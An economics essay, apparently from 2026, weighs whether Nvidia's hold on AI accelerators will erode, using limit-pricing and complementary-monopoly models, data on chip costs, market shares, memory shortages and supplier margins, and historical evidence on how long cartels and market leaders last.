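Worcester (1957) argued in *Why "Dominant Firms" Decline* that a leader without a cost advantage tends to lose its position, because a price that is profitable for the leader is also profitable for newcomers. Caputo (2012) explains in *A Dynamic Limit Pricing Model of the Firm* that early research left such a firm with two main options. It could charge the most profitable price today and let its share decline, or set a price low enough to keep all rivals out.

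Gaskins (1971), in *Dynamic limit pricing*, let the leader change its price over time. Rivals in his model enter in proportion to how far the price exceeds their costs:

yearly growth in rivals' sales = K × (p − p̄)

Here p is the leader's price, p̄ is the "limit price" at which a rival just covers its costs, and K measures how fast rivals respond. Suppose rivals need $20,000 a chip to cover their costs, and each year they raise their annual sales by 10 chips for every $1,000 the leader charges above that. At a price of $40,000, their annual sales grow by 200 chips each year, and at $25,000 they grow by 50. A high price earns the leader more now but reduces its sales in every later year. If the leader starts with few rivals, its best plan is to set a high price and lower it gradually to $20,000. Entry then stops, but the rivals already in the market remain.

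Gaskins's equations also give the yearly sales that the leader keeps in the long run:

(p̄ − c) × (K/r + b)

The leader's unit cost is c, r is the interest rate at which it discounts future profit, and b is the number of chips by which total demand falls for each $1,000 increase in price. If c is $15,000, r is 10% and b is 20, the leader keeps sales of 5 × (100 + 20), or 600 chips a year, which is a 60% share of a 1,000-chip market. If its cost advantage halves, so does its share. A leader with no cost advantage eventually loses all its sales, but letting that happen is still its most profitable choice, because keeping its customers would have meant selling at cost from the start.

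A leader that puts more weight on immediate profits gives up more of its market. Waldman and Jensen's textbook, *Introduction*, adds another motive, the fear that aggressive behaviour towards competitors will attract antitrust attention. U.S. Steel may have acted on this fear. Its share of the American market fell from two-thirds in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s, which fits the theory. But the historians McCraw and Reinhardt doubt that the company calculated its profits so carefully. They give more weight to its chairman's wish for stable prices, his fear of an antitrust suit and the company's organizational weaknesses.

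*The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe* (Berck and Perloff, 1987) corrects a flaw in Gaskins's model, in which rival firms assume that today's profits will last forever. The paper keeps his other assumptions but gives the rivals foresight. A leader with lower costs then drives all of them out. It starts with a high price, cuts it below the rivals' costs (but never below its own) until they leave, and then raises it back to the limit price. Fewer rivals enter because they can see the low prices coming. In one worked example, Gaskins's version ends with 50 rival firms, while the version with foresight peaks at about 21 and ends with none. The leader also earns more when rivals have foresight, so it has a reason to announce its plans.

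Nvidia announces its chips years ahead, though not their prices. But the leading firm in Berck and Perloff's model can produce as much as it likes, whereas Nvidia can't sell large numbers of cheap accelerators while it is short of memory. The model's result also depends on the leader having lower costs than its rivals.

### How much cheaper rival chips are

The table compares costs using estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. It shows each chip's estimated price divided by its computing power.

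| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Google TPUv7 | $11,700 | $5,000 |

On these numbers, Google pays about two-thirds less for computing power than Nvidia's customers do. The profit margins that Jensen Huang quoted to Dwarkesh Patel implied a saving of only 14%. The comparison somewhat overstates Google's and Amazon's savings, because it covers what they pay their suppliers but leaves out their own design teams. Nvidia's price also includes some server hardware, and the comparison uses theoretical speed, which is not the same as useful work. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cover large design costs.

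Nvidia's costs are not obviously lower than Google's. A B200 costs about $2,500 per H100-equivalent to make. In Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Broadcom's assumed gross margin on TPUs is 50 to 65%. That puts the cost of making a TPUv7 at between $1,800 and $2,500 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's advantage in Gaskins's sense is therefore mostly Broadcom's profit. Google could reduce it by bargaining with Broadcom or by giving more work to Taiwan's MediaTek, which already helps it with custom chips. (Memory has become much more expensive since these estimates, for Nvidia and Google alike.)

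### Nvidia's share since 2022

Gaskins's model predicts rapid entry when the price gap is this large, and at first sight the data fit this prediction. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied all the computing power shipped in early 2022, but only about 65% of the total shipped between then and the end of 2025.

Most of this fall comes from how Epoch AI collected its data. The data cover only Nvidia's chips for most of 2022, add Google's at the end of that year, and add those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024. Nvidia's share of new computing power appears to fall from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next, when those three companies enter the data. Measured against Google alone, it fell from 84% to 82%.

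A fair comparison has to begin in 2024. The middle column below comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Share of new computing power | Jan–Mar 2024 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61.8% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Google | 13.1% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 14.3% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| AMD | 5.9% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Huawei | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Nvidia's share has hardly changed in more than two years, while Google's has nearly doubled, mostly by taking share from Nvidia's other rivals. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined total fell from 82% to 71%.

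Part of Amazon's apparent decline comes from a change in estimates. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, but the first column still uses the old estimate. Applying the same cut there would put Amazon at about 11% and Nvidia at 64%. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%. A revision that large changes Nvidia's share by three or four percentage points, about as much as the share has changed since 2024.

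In November 2026 the historian Chris Miller told Marketplace that Nvidia's share had been slipping for about a year. The drop from 65.5% to 62.5% is consistent with that but well within the margin of error. The evidence for Google's rise is much stronger than the evidence for Nvidia's decline.

### Rivals that now sell their chips

Google first built TPUs for its own services and then rented them out through its cloud. It now offers them in two further ways, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Customers such as Anthropic can buy complete TPU systems for their own data centres, and a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone offers TPUs through a separate cloud business. Selling TPUs gives every large Nvidia customer an alternative, whereas keeping them in-house would remove only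 Google's own demand from the market.

Google's sales of TPU systems are still small. It delivered the first systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and its chief financial officer said most of the revenue would come in 2027 (Tunguz, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects the volume to jump from only 0.3 gigawatts in the last six months of 2026 to 3.2 the next year, and to reach 4.2 the year after. It forecasts revenue of $84 billion from these sales in 2027, about a ninth of what Nvidia expects to sell in roughly the same year.

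That forecast works out at about $26 billion a gigawatt, compared with the $40 billion that Nvidia says it can earn from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. A gigawatt of TPUs may do less computing, so the discount could be smaller than it looks. Morgan Stanley also assumes that Google will earn a gross margin of only 30% after Broadcom takes its profit. This fits the erosion view, which predicts that rivals will accept lower margins than Nvidia's.

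Google's partners have also copied Nvidia's practice of backing its customers' borrowing. Broadcom has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, while Nvidia has said it would cover at most 25% of a deal, according to Hindustan Times.

Amazon rents its Trainium chips to outside customers through its cloud, and Anthropic is a major user. Amazon says that PyTorch, a widely used set of AI programming tools, runs on Trainium without modification, which should make it easier for smaller customers to switch. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 chip in January 2026 and promised 30% better performance per dollar. Anthropic is reportedly discussing renting Microsoft's chips as well. Meta announced four chips in March 2026 and has a development agreement with Broadcom that runs to 2029. Microsoft and Meta each produce far fewer chips of their own than Google or Amazon,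 according to Epoch AI.

AMD, the rival whose business most resembles Nvidia's, increased its data-centre revenue by 97% in the year to September 2026, but Nvidia's more than doubled over roughly the same period. AMD's share of their combined data-centre revenue fell from about 7.8% to 7.3%, even with its server processors included. New orders could change this. Oracle planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips in 2026, and Meta planned a gigawatt of them. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Hindustan Times that data-centre operators would buy other companies' chips if those companies could supply them. That fits a low f, because it suggests that rivals' sales are limited by supply rather than demand.

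Huawei has grown because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. It shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, nearly three times as many as in early 2024, although its share fell because the world total grew faster. Its Ascend 910C costs $26,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than Nvidia's chips cost for the same computing power, so Huawei would struggle to sell it in open competition. Epoch AI estimates that China provided about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. The controls have given Huawei customers it would not have gained from Nvidia's high prices alone, along with money and experience for designing its next chips.

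### Nvidia's old chips as competitors

A company that sells a long-lasting product also competes with itself. Ronald Coase made this point in 1972 with the example of one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some at a high price, the owner would be tempted to sell more at a lower price, and buyers who expected this would wait for the lower price.

The same could happen with chips. In the earlier example of a monopoly, the seller charged $30,000 for a chip that cost $10,000 to make, and a third customer, who valued it at $15,000, didn't buy one. Once the first two customers have bought, the seller can earn another $5,000 by offering the third a chip for $15,000. If the first two expect that offer and can wait for it, they won't pay $30,000. Coase conjectured that a seller able to cut its price often enough would have to charge little more than cost from the start.

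A product that wears out gives the seller some protection, because customers have to buy again. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, showed that when the good depreciates, Coase's result is only one of several possible outcomes, and in others the monopolist keeps the product scarce and keeps earning a profit. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, and annual releases make old chips less attractive well before they fail. Waiting also puts an AI developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are buying now.

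The larger threat to Nvidia comes from chips it has already sold. It shipped about 13.6 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, about two-thirds of them in 2025. That total was less than five times its shipments in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments stopped growing and chips lasted four years, each quarter's new chips would compete with a stock 16 times as large. Rapid growth has so far spared Nvidia this problem, and the shortage has even raised the rent on its old Hopper chips, but a slowdown would expose Nvidia to it. Google and Amazon are safer where they rent out their own chips, because they still own the older chips and so have a reason not to undercut them.

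### Whether the case for competition in AI models extends to chips

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) offers a broader argument for expecting competition. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing the total output Q in one firm, then C(Q) is lower than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however Q is divided between two firms. The AI industry might seem to fit this definition because training an advanced model is expensive and answering each question is cheap.

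Goldstein and Salib think single-firm control doesn't last, because a follower can get close to the leader for much less money. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, its best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, while each further gain in ability needs far more computing than the last.

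Goldstein and Salib apply this argument only to AI models and expressly set aside the markets for chips, foundries and cloud computing. In a footnote, they describe Google's TPUs as a challenge to Nvidia's earlier near-monopoly, but they don't develop the point.

Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI models are cheap to copy does not apply well to chips. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone can download a copy, but a rival chip designer needs wafers, memory and packaging for every chip it sells. They also argue that user data no longer gives the leading AI developer much of an advantage. That argument does not apply to CUDA, which becomes more useful to each programmer as others write code for it.

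They also argue that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large compared with the market, and this part of their reasoning does apply to chips. By their estimate, a $1 billion training run and $5 billion in running costs can bring in over $10 billion of revenue. The cost of chip design is even smaller compared with its market. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's research and other operating expenses were less than 9% of its revenue. A rival with a quarter of Nvidia's sales could match that budget by spending 35% of its own revenue, and would still make a profit if its gross margin were close to Nvidia's. The market can pay for several chip designers, so the obstacle to entry is the supply of parts and software more than the cost of design.

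### Falling share and rising profit

A leading firm's profit can grow even as its market share falls. Suppose customers spend $100 billion on accelerators, and the leader has 80% of the market and a 75% gross margin. Its gross profit is $60 billion. If spending doubles while its share falls to 60%, its sales rise from $80 billion to $120 billion, and its gross profit rises too as long as its margin stays above 50%.

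Nvidia has lost market share to Google's TPU since 2023, yet in the quarter ending October 2026 it sold seven times as much data-centre equipment as in all of fiscal 2023, when sales were $15 billion. A firm in this position can fail a test of control based on market share but easily pass one based on profit. It also has little reason to cut prices to defend its share, since it can sell everything it makes.

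But growing demand also helps Nvidia's rivals. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPUs provided 976,000 H100-equivalents, more than Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together had shipped in the first quarter of 2024. Google reached this scale with a market share of less than 25%, and without reducing Nvidia's sales. If demand stops growing, Google will already have the designs, software and outside customers to compete for Nvidia's buyers, and both companies will have chips to spare.

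## The case that control moves to another step of the supply chain

An accelerator needs a logic chip (the processor itself), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. On the third view, the rent in AI compute goes to whichever of these steps has the least capacity. When that step expands, the rent passes to the next-scarcest one, so a firm can lose its rent without losing customers to a rival.

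Suppose the industry has enough logic chips for 30 accelerators a month, enough memory for 14 and enough packaging for 10. Customers would pay $30,000 each for 10 accelerators, or $26,000 each for 14. At first, packaging limits output to 10. Memory makers have spare stock and undercut each other to sell it, so packaging firms can claim most of the rent. If packaging capacity doubles to 20, memory limits output to 14, and most of the rent goes to the memory makers even though they have changed nothing.

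Control moves fully to the scarce step only if sellers compete at every other step. A seller with few competitors, such as Nvidia, can keep some of the rent even when another part is the bottleneck.

### Several monopolists in one product

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analyzed what happens when a different monopolist sells each input to a product. His example was brass, which is made from copper and zinc. A simple version assumes zero costs and the demand curve P = a − Q, where P is the total price, Q is the number sold and a is the price at which nobody buys.

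A single owner of every input earns Q(a − Q). This is largest when Q = a/2, so the price is also a/2.

Three separate owners charge p₁, p₂ and p₃, and customers pay the sum. The first owner earns p₁(a − p₁ − p₂ − p₃), which is largest when p₁ = (a − p₂ − p₃)/2. The other two face the same problem, so each charges a/4. The total price is 3a/4, and customers buy a/4, half as much as before.

The table applies this to chips, with a set at $40,000 and customers buying one more chip for every $1,000 off the price.

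| Separate owners | Total price | Chips sold | Profit per owner | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 20 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | $26,667 | 13.3 | $177,778 | $355,556 |
| 3 | $30,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Separate owners charge so much that they reduce their combined profit, because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price. If three owners split the $20,000 price of a chip equally and sell 20 chips, each earns $6,667 per chip. If one then raises its price by $1,000, it loses one sale but still gains $12,333, while the other two together lose $13,333.

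Integration removes this problem. If the three owners merged, their combined profit would rise by $100,000 and customers would pay $10,000 less per chip. A contract that fixes prices and quantities could achieve the same. But if only two owners merged, their combined profit would fall from $200,000 to $177,778, because the third owner would respond to their lower price by raising its own. On these numbers, if a chip designer bought a memory maker, all the benefit could go to TSMC.

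Akimitsu cites a related result that Joseph Spengler published in 1950, about monopolists that sell to one another in sequence. Each adds its margin to a price that already includes the previous firm's margin. In the example, the final price with three monopolists is $35,000. The AI supply chain is closer to this arrangement, since memory makers and TSMC sell to Nvidia, which sells to cloud companies.

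Both models let firms make as much as they like. If the industry could build only 10 chips, a single owner would also charge $30,000, so integration would not lower the price. During a shortage, the main reason to integrate is to secure supply. Nvidia does this through supply contracts, and Elon Musk would do it by owning his planned Terafab chip factory. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines in them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

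### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. An AI chip designer can therefore get more logic chips by outbidding a phone maker. But nearly all the packaging and HBM already goes into AI chips, so a designer can get more only by taking it from another AI chip designer or waiting for new factories.

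To calculate these shares, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company made and multiplied that by the logic, memory and packaging in each type of chip. It divided the totals by world supply, which it estimated from TSMC's revenue, Micron's figures for the size of the HBM market and analysts' reports on packaging capacity. It also adjusted the dates, because memory and packaging go into a chip about eight weeks before it ships. Epoch AI checked one part of its estimates against SemiAnalysis's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, which were somewhat lower in every quarter of 2025. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

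Packaging was the scarcest step in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 80–85%. By then, HBM had run short. The four designers took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, and Nvidia's share of HBM alone rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

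Part of that rise came from US export controls, which closed off the Chinese market after Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024 alone. The loss of Chinese buyers raised the American designers' share of HBM but also left more HBM for them, so the rise in their share overstates how much the market tightened. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, which is better evidence of a shortage.

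As the shortage shifted to memory, memory's share of the four designers' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The rise in memory's share is probably real, because the ranges for the two periods (48–56% and 60–67%) don't overlap if only the cost of memory is uncertain. They do overlap if every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction.

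Memory's share of spending can grow, however, without memory makers earning a larger rent. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the H200's 141, so memory would have taken up more of the budget even if the price per gigabyte had stayed the same.

### Who collected the profit

Profit margins are a better test of where the rent went. The table shows each company's operating profit in its latest quarter.

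| Company | Step | Operating profit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Memory | $43.8 billion | 80.7% |
| SK hynix | Memory | $62.2 billion | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | Mostly memory | $79.8 billion | 72% |
| Nvidia | Chip design | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | Logic and packaging | $27.4 billion | 58.7% |
| ASML | Lithography | €5.2 billion | 44.4% |

All three memory makers now have higher margins than Nvidia. SK hynix (2026) reported a margin of 80% for July to September, up from about 47% a year earlier. Micron's margin rose from 32.3% to 80.7% in a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). Samsung's figures, which include its foundry, come from Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026). Together, the three earned about $186 billion in one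 quarter, well over twice as much as Nvidia.

Much of that money came from outside AI. Micron's operating margin was 88% on consumer memory and 76% on memory for cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. HBM takes up factory capacity that could make ordinary memory, so buyers of phones and laptops also pay more because of the AI shortage. Rising costs pushed even Samsung's own mobile and networks business into a loss of 0.6 trillion won. Micron also has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices and expects HBM's profitability to move closer to that of ordinary memory, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*.

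Nvidia has given up little profit so far. Colette Kress blamed memory prices for the expected fall in its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. In August 2026 she told investors that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions" and that prices had risen more than it expected, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that in November she kept the forecast and called that margin the low point.

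The German investor article *Der erste Earnings Call ohne Jensen Huang* instead cites the initial cost of launching Vera Rubin, which is plausible as a second cause. TSMC's gross margin also fell in the third quarter of 2026 as it shipped more chips from its new 2-nanometre lines, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

The amount is small, whatever the mix of causes. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion for the quarter, so a margin of 71.5% instead of 74.8% would leave it with $4.3 billion less. The three memory makers earned over 40 times that amount in their latest quarter.

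Nvidia's percentage margin can fall even when it earns just as much on each system. A system that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75%. If memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia adds $5 to the price, the margin falls to 71.4%, but Nvidia still earns $75. Nvidia is absorbing the extra cost until higher server prices take effect in early 2027. If its own price then rose by 15%, from $100 to $115, and its margin settled at 72.5%, it would earn about $83 on the same system.

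The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* treats the increase as evidence of the memory makers' leverage, because even Nvidia could not absorb their prices. If customers keep buying at the higher price, the increase also shows Nvidia's hold on them. The third view is right that memory makers gained most from the memory shortage, but demand has grown so quickly that they could earn very large excess profits without taking much of Nvidia's.

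Nvidia has lost more of its power to decide who gets supplied. In August 2026 Jensen Huang said supply would let the company grow 70% in fiscal 2028, although demand was much greater, according to Asianet Newsable's *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases*. SK hynix says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers and that its memory is effectively sold out through 2029. Any chip designer's growth now depends partly on how SK hynix divides its output.

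SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it benefits if customers believe this, because they will sign longer contracts. If Huang is right that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years, this one will end by about 2028. Memory profits have collapsed before, as in the glut of 2023, when all three companies lost money on memory.

### OpenAI's memory agreements

OpenAI owned almost no AI compute, but it tried to secure memory itself instead of leaving that to a chip designer. On 1 October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix, with a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres. Estimates at the time put this at up to 40% of world DRAM output, which everyone else would also need to draw on.

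Memory prices then rose steeply. Micron's margin was 32.3% in the quarter just before the agreements and 80.7% in the same quarter a year later. SK hynix's average DRAM price was still rising in July to September 2026, by a percentage in the high twenties, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). At that rate, prices double in three quarters.

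Despite the timing, the case for blaming OpenAI is weak. A letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and HBM was already short before October. In November 2025 the research firm Counterpoint forecast that server memory prices could double by the end of 2026. According to *Preise für Server sollen laut Bericht um mehr als 15 Prozent steigen*, it cited Nvidia's switch to using the kind of memory found in smartphones in its AI servers. The agreements may still have pushed prices up by making other buyers hurry to sign their own contracts.

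### Why TSMC and ASML charge less than they could

Among these suppliers, those at the most concentrated steps have the lowest margins. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has the lowest margin, and the three memory makers have the highest.

TSMC could almost certainly charge AI companies more. The four designers spent about $7 billion on logic chips in 2025, about 13% of their $52 billion component bill. Doubling the price would have cost them another $7 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in every two weeks that autumn. TSMC has raised its operating margin, but only from 50.6% to 58.7% in the year to September 2026 (ANI, *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion*, 2026).

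One likely reason TSMC charges less than it could is that companies other than these AI chip designers bought about 88% of advanced logic in 2025. A price that Nvidia would hardly notice could drive away makers of phones and PCs. This can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC could charge different customers different prices. Gaskins's model of a leading firm that holds its price down to discourage rivals suggests another reason. If TSMC charged as much as customers could bear, they would have a stronger incentive to help pay for Samsung's and Intel's expansion.

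Packaging is the easiest place for chip designers to start reducing their reliance on TSMC. TSMC's CoWoS process sets the processor and memory side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring. Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces that layer with small silicon bridges in the board underneath. Intel will package processors that TSMC has made, so a designer can leave TSMC's packaging queue without moving its processor to another foundry.

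Amkor and China's SJ Semiconductor are also expanding. DIGITIMES forecast that worldwide capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would total 1.3 million wafers in 2026, with the similar processes providing 28%, and considered a shortage that year unlikely. These alternatives limit what TSMC can charge for packaging, even if few designers use them. But they add few accelerators to the total supply while memory is the scarcest part.

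ASML has few customers, all large enough to bargain hard. They plan factories years ahead, so ASML has reason to keep its prices predictable. Its operating margin rose from 32.8% to 44.4% in a year, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). ASML now expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. If both memory makers and foundries are waiting for its machines, the order in which ASML delivers them will affect whether the shortage of memory chips or of foundry capacity ends first, a power that its modest margin does not reflect.

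Memory makers have less reason to hold prices down. They sell similar products, so one that kept its price low would give up profit without stopping the other two from charging more. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. If that happens, TSMC will have its best opportunity yet to raise prices, and its response will give a clearer sign of whether the company has been keeping them down by choice.

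### Where the three views disagree

Nvidia's profits in 2026 are compatible with all three views, because almost every supplier does well in a shortage. The views differ on how long supply will take to catch up and what will happen once it does. Companies have controlled other critical inputs, and how long they kept their market share, margins and power to exclude gives some idea of what to expect.

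The two views also differ on the market for rented compute. On the first, the largest providers should be able to keep their customers and margins. On the second, rents should fall towards cost as more companies enter, since anyone who can buy accelerators can rent them out.

Bargaining power could determine who gets the excess profit even if no new competitor appears. Hyperscalers account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but it is unclear how much of its margin they could bargain away.

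None of the three views includes much about politics, although export controls have already moved Chinese customers from Nvidia to Huawei and cut them off from Samsung's HBM. Companies can lobby for rules that protect their position, and governments can take control of supply and later give it back.

Who owns or directs a company is a separate question from whether the company controls an input. A company may control an input for decades, yet suddenly come under a different person's direction. One person may also own enough of several steps in the supply chain to keep control after a shortage at any one of them ends.

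## How long control of other critical inputs lasted

A single firm can control an input, and so can a cartel, which is a group of firms that agree to keep prices up or output down. Economists have studied cartels much more, because there are hundreds of them and many left court records. But a cartel can collapse when a member secretly sells more than its quota or demands a bigger one. A single firm doesn't face this risk, so the record of cartels probably understates how long one firm could have controlled the same markets.

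### Agreements among several firms

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) provides the broadest evidence. It compares nine statistical samples of cartels, whose average life ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. Roughly half the cartels lasted less than five years, but between 12% and 37%, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. Levenstein and Suslow also collected detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries. These cartels lasted a mean of 14 years but a median of only six, because a few lasted extremely long, such as 40 years in South African cement and 100 in diamonds.

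The average lifetimes depend heavily on whether they include cartels that a war cut short. In Suslow's sample of international cartels from 1920 to 1939, the mean is 8.3 years for all cartels, but 3.7 years without those still running when the Second World War broke out. The 10-year average comes from Japanese export cartels, which their government actively supported.

In Paul Eckbo's 1976 survey of international commodity cartels, one sample of 23 cartels lasted 3.8 years on average and another of 29 lasted 4.6 years. These averages do not include an iodine cartel that lasted 61 years. Adding it would raise the combined average from about 4.2 years to 5.3.

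Eckbo called a cartel efficient if it raised its price to at least 200% above unit cost, and 19 of them did. That is a gross margin of at least 67%, which Nvidia's 74.8% exceeds. The efficient cartels lasted longer than the others, 5 years versus 3.1 in one sample and 8 versus 2.7 in the other. This does not fit well with the view that high profits quickly attract rivals. The most likely explanation is that industries that are hard to enter allow cartels both to charge high prices and to last longer.

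Internal conflict ended 44% of the cartels in Eckbo's first sample and 59% in the second. A rough calculation that removes this cause suggests how long the cartels might have lasted as single firms. Cartels in the second sample lasted 4.6 years on average, so if each cause of collapse occurs at a constant rate, they broke up at about 22% a year. Without internal conflict, the rate would be 9% a year, for an average life of about 11 years. The same calculation gives 6.7 years for the first sample.

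However, the risk of a breakup changes as a cartel ages. One study that Levenstein and Suslow cite found that a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. The threat of entry grows over time because outsiders need time to respond to high prices. In the 19 industry histories, entry was the main cause of just over a third of the breakdowns, and disputes over terms caused about a quarter. Secret cheating, the main focus of cartel theory, caused fewer than one in ten.

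Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They estimated how each feature of a cartel affected its risk of ending in a given year, distinguishing antitrust action from other causes of collapse. A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their allocation, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that punished members for cheating were more likely to collapse. The risk of ending from any cause rose after 1995, when authorities began to pursue international cartels more aggressively.

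Cartels also broke up more often when real interest rates were high, according to Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which analysed more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. High rates make future profits worth less today, so a member has more to gain by taking extra sales now. A single firm faces a milder version of this trade-off between present and future profits, as in Gaskins's model.

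### What one seller could earn from oil, bauxite and copper

Pindyck (1976), in *Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources*, assumed no conflict among cartel members, which makes his results more useful for judging a single firm. He treated each cartel as one seller facing world demand minus outside producers' supply. He then found the prices that would maximize its profit over several decades and compared that profit with what the same producers would earn by competing. The table shows cartel profit as a multiple of competitive profit. Each range runs from the multiple at a 5% discount rate to the larger multiple at a 10% rate.

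| Input | Members' share of non-Communist output | Long-run multiple | First five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | about two-thirds | 1.54–1.94 | 1.77–5.78 |
| Bauxite, the ore of aluminium | 74% | 1.63–4.95 | 3.87–11.89 |
| Copper | 32% | 1.08–1.31 | 0.91–1.40 |

Copper producers had little to gain from a cartel because they held only a third of the market, and high prices quickly increased the supply of scrap copper. Oil and bauxite cartels make much of their gain early. In Pindyck's model, a 10% rise in the oil price from $12 a barrel cuts demand by only 0.9% in the first year but by 9% in the long run. The oil cartel therefore does best to start at $13 or $14, let the price fall to about $10 within five years and raise it slowly afterwards. The bauxite price has a ceiling of about $15.60 a ton, at which it becomes worthwhile to get aluminium from clay.

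OPEC's members made enormous profits in the 1970s, but their share of world oil output fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985 as other countries expanded production and consumers used less. *OPEC and other commodity cartels* argues that OPEC was never much of a cartel. It describes Saudi Arabia as a dominant producer alongside several groups with different behaviour, which is closer to a leading firm with smaller rivals. Jamaica sharply raised its taxes on bauxite in 1974 and then lost sales to other members of its producers' association.

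Nvidia's 62.5% share of new computing power is close to the shares the oil and bauxite producers held, and rival chip designers also need years to expand. In Pindyck's model, profits are very high while rivals expand, even when the long-run advantage is modest. A few years of 75% margins are therefore weak evidence that Nvidia will keep them.

### How long market leaders stay ahead

A firm can lead its market for decades by luck. In a long game of coin tossing, one player often stays ahead for most of the game even though neither has an advantage. *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) therefore compared real market leaders with a benchmark in which market shares move at random, using 23 years of data on 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, starting in the mid-1970s.

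In 27 industries the original leader stayed ahead throughout, and in 18 it lost the lead. Random movement would have produced about 25 losses, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 19. Leaders therefore lasted longer than chance predicts, though not by a wide margin. Sutton found no change of leader in the seven most concentrated industries, and no new entrant took the lead in any of the 45.

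Industries that changed leaders in the first five years went on to change leaders about as often as in the random benchmark, while the rest changed leaders less often than the benchmark. Sutton could not explain the difference with the characteristics economists usually use to classify industries.

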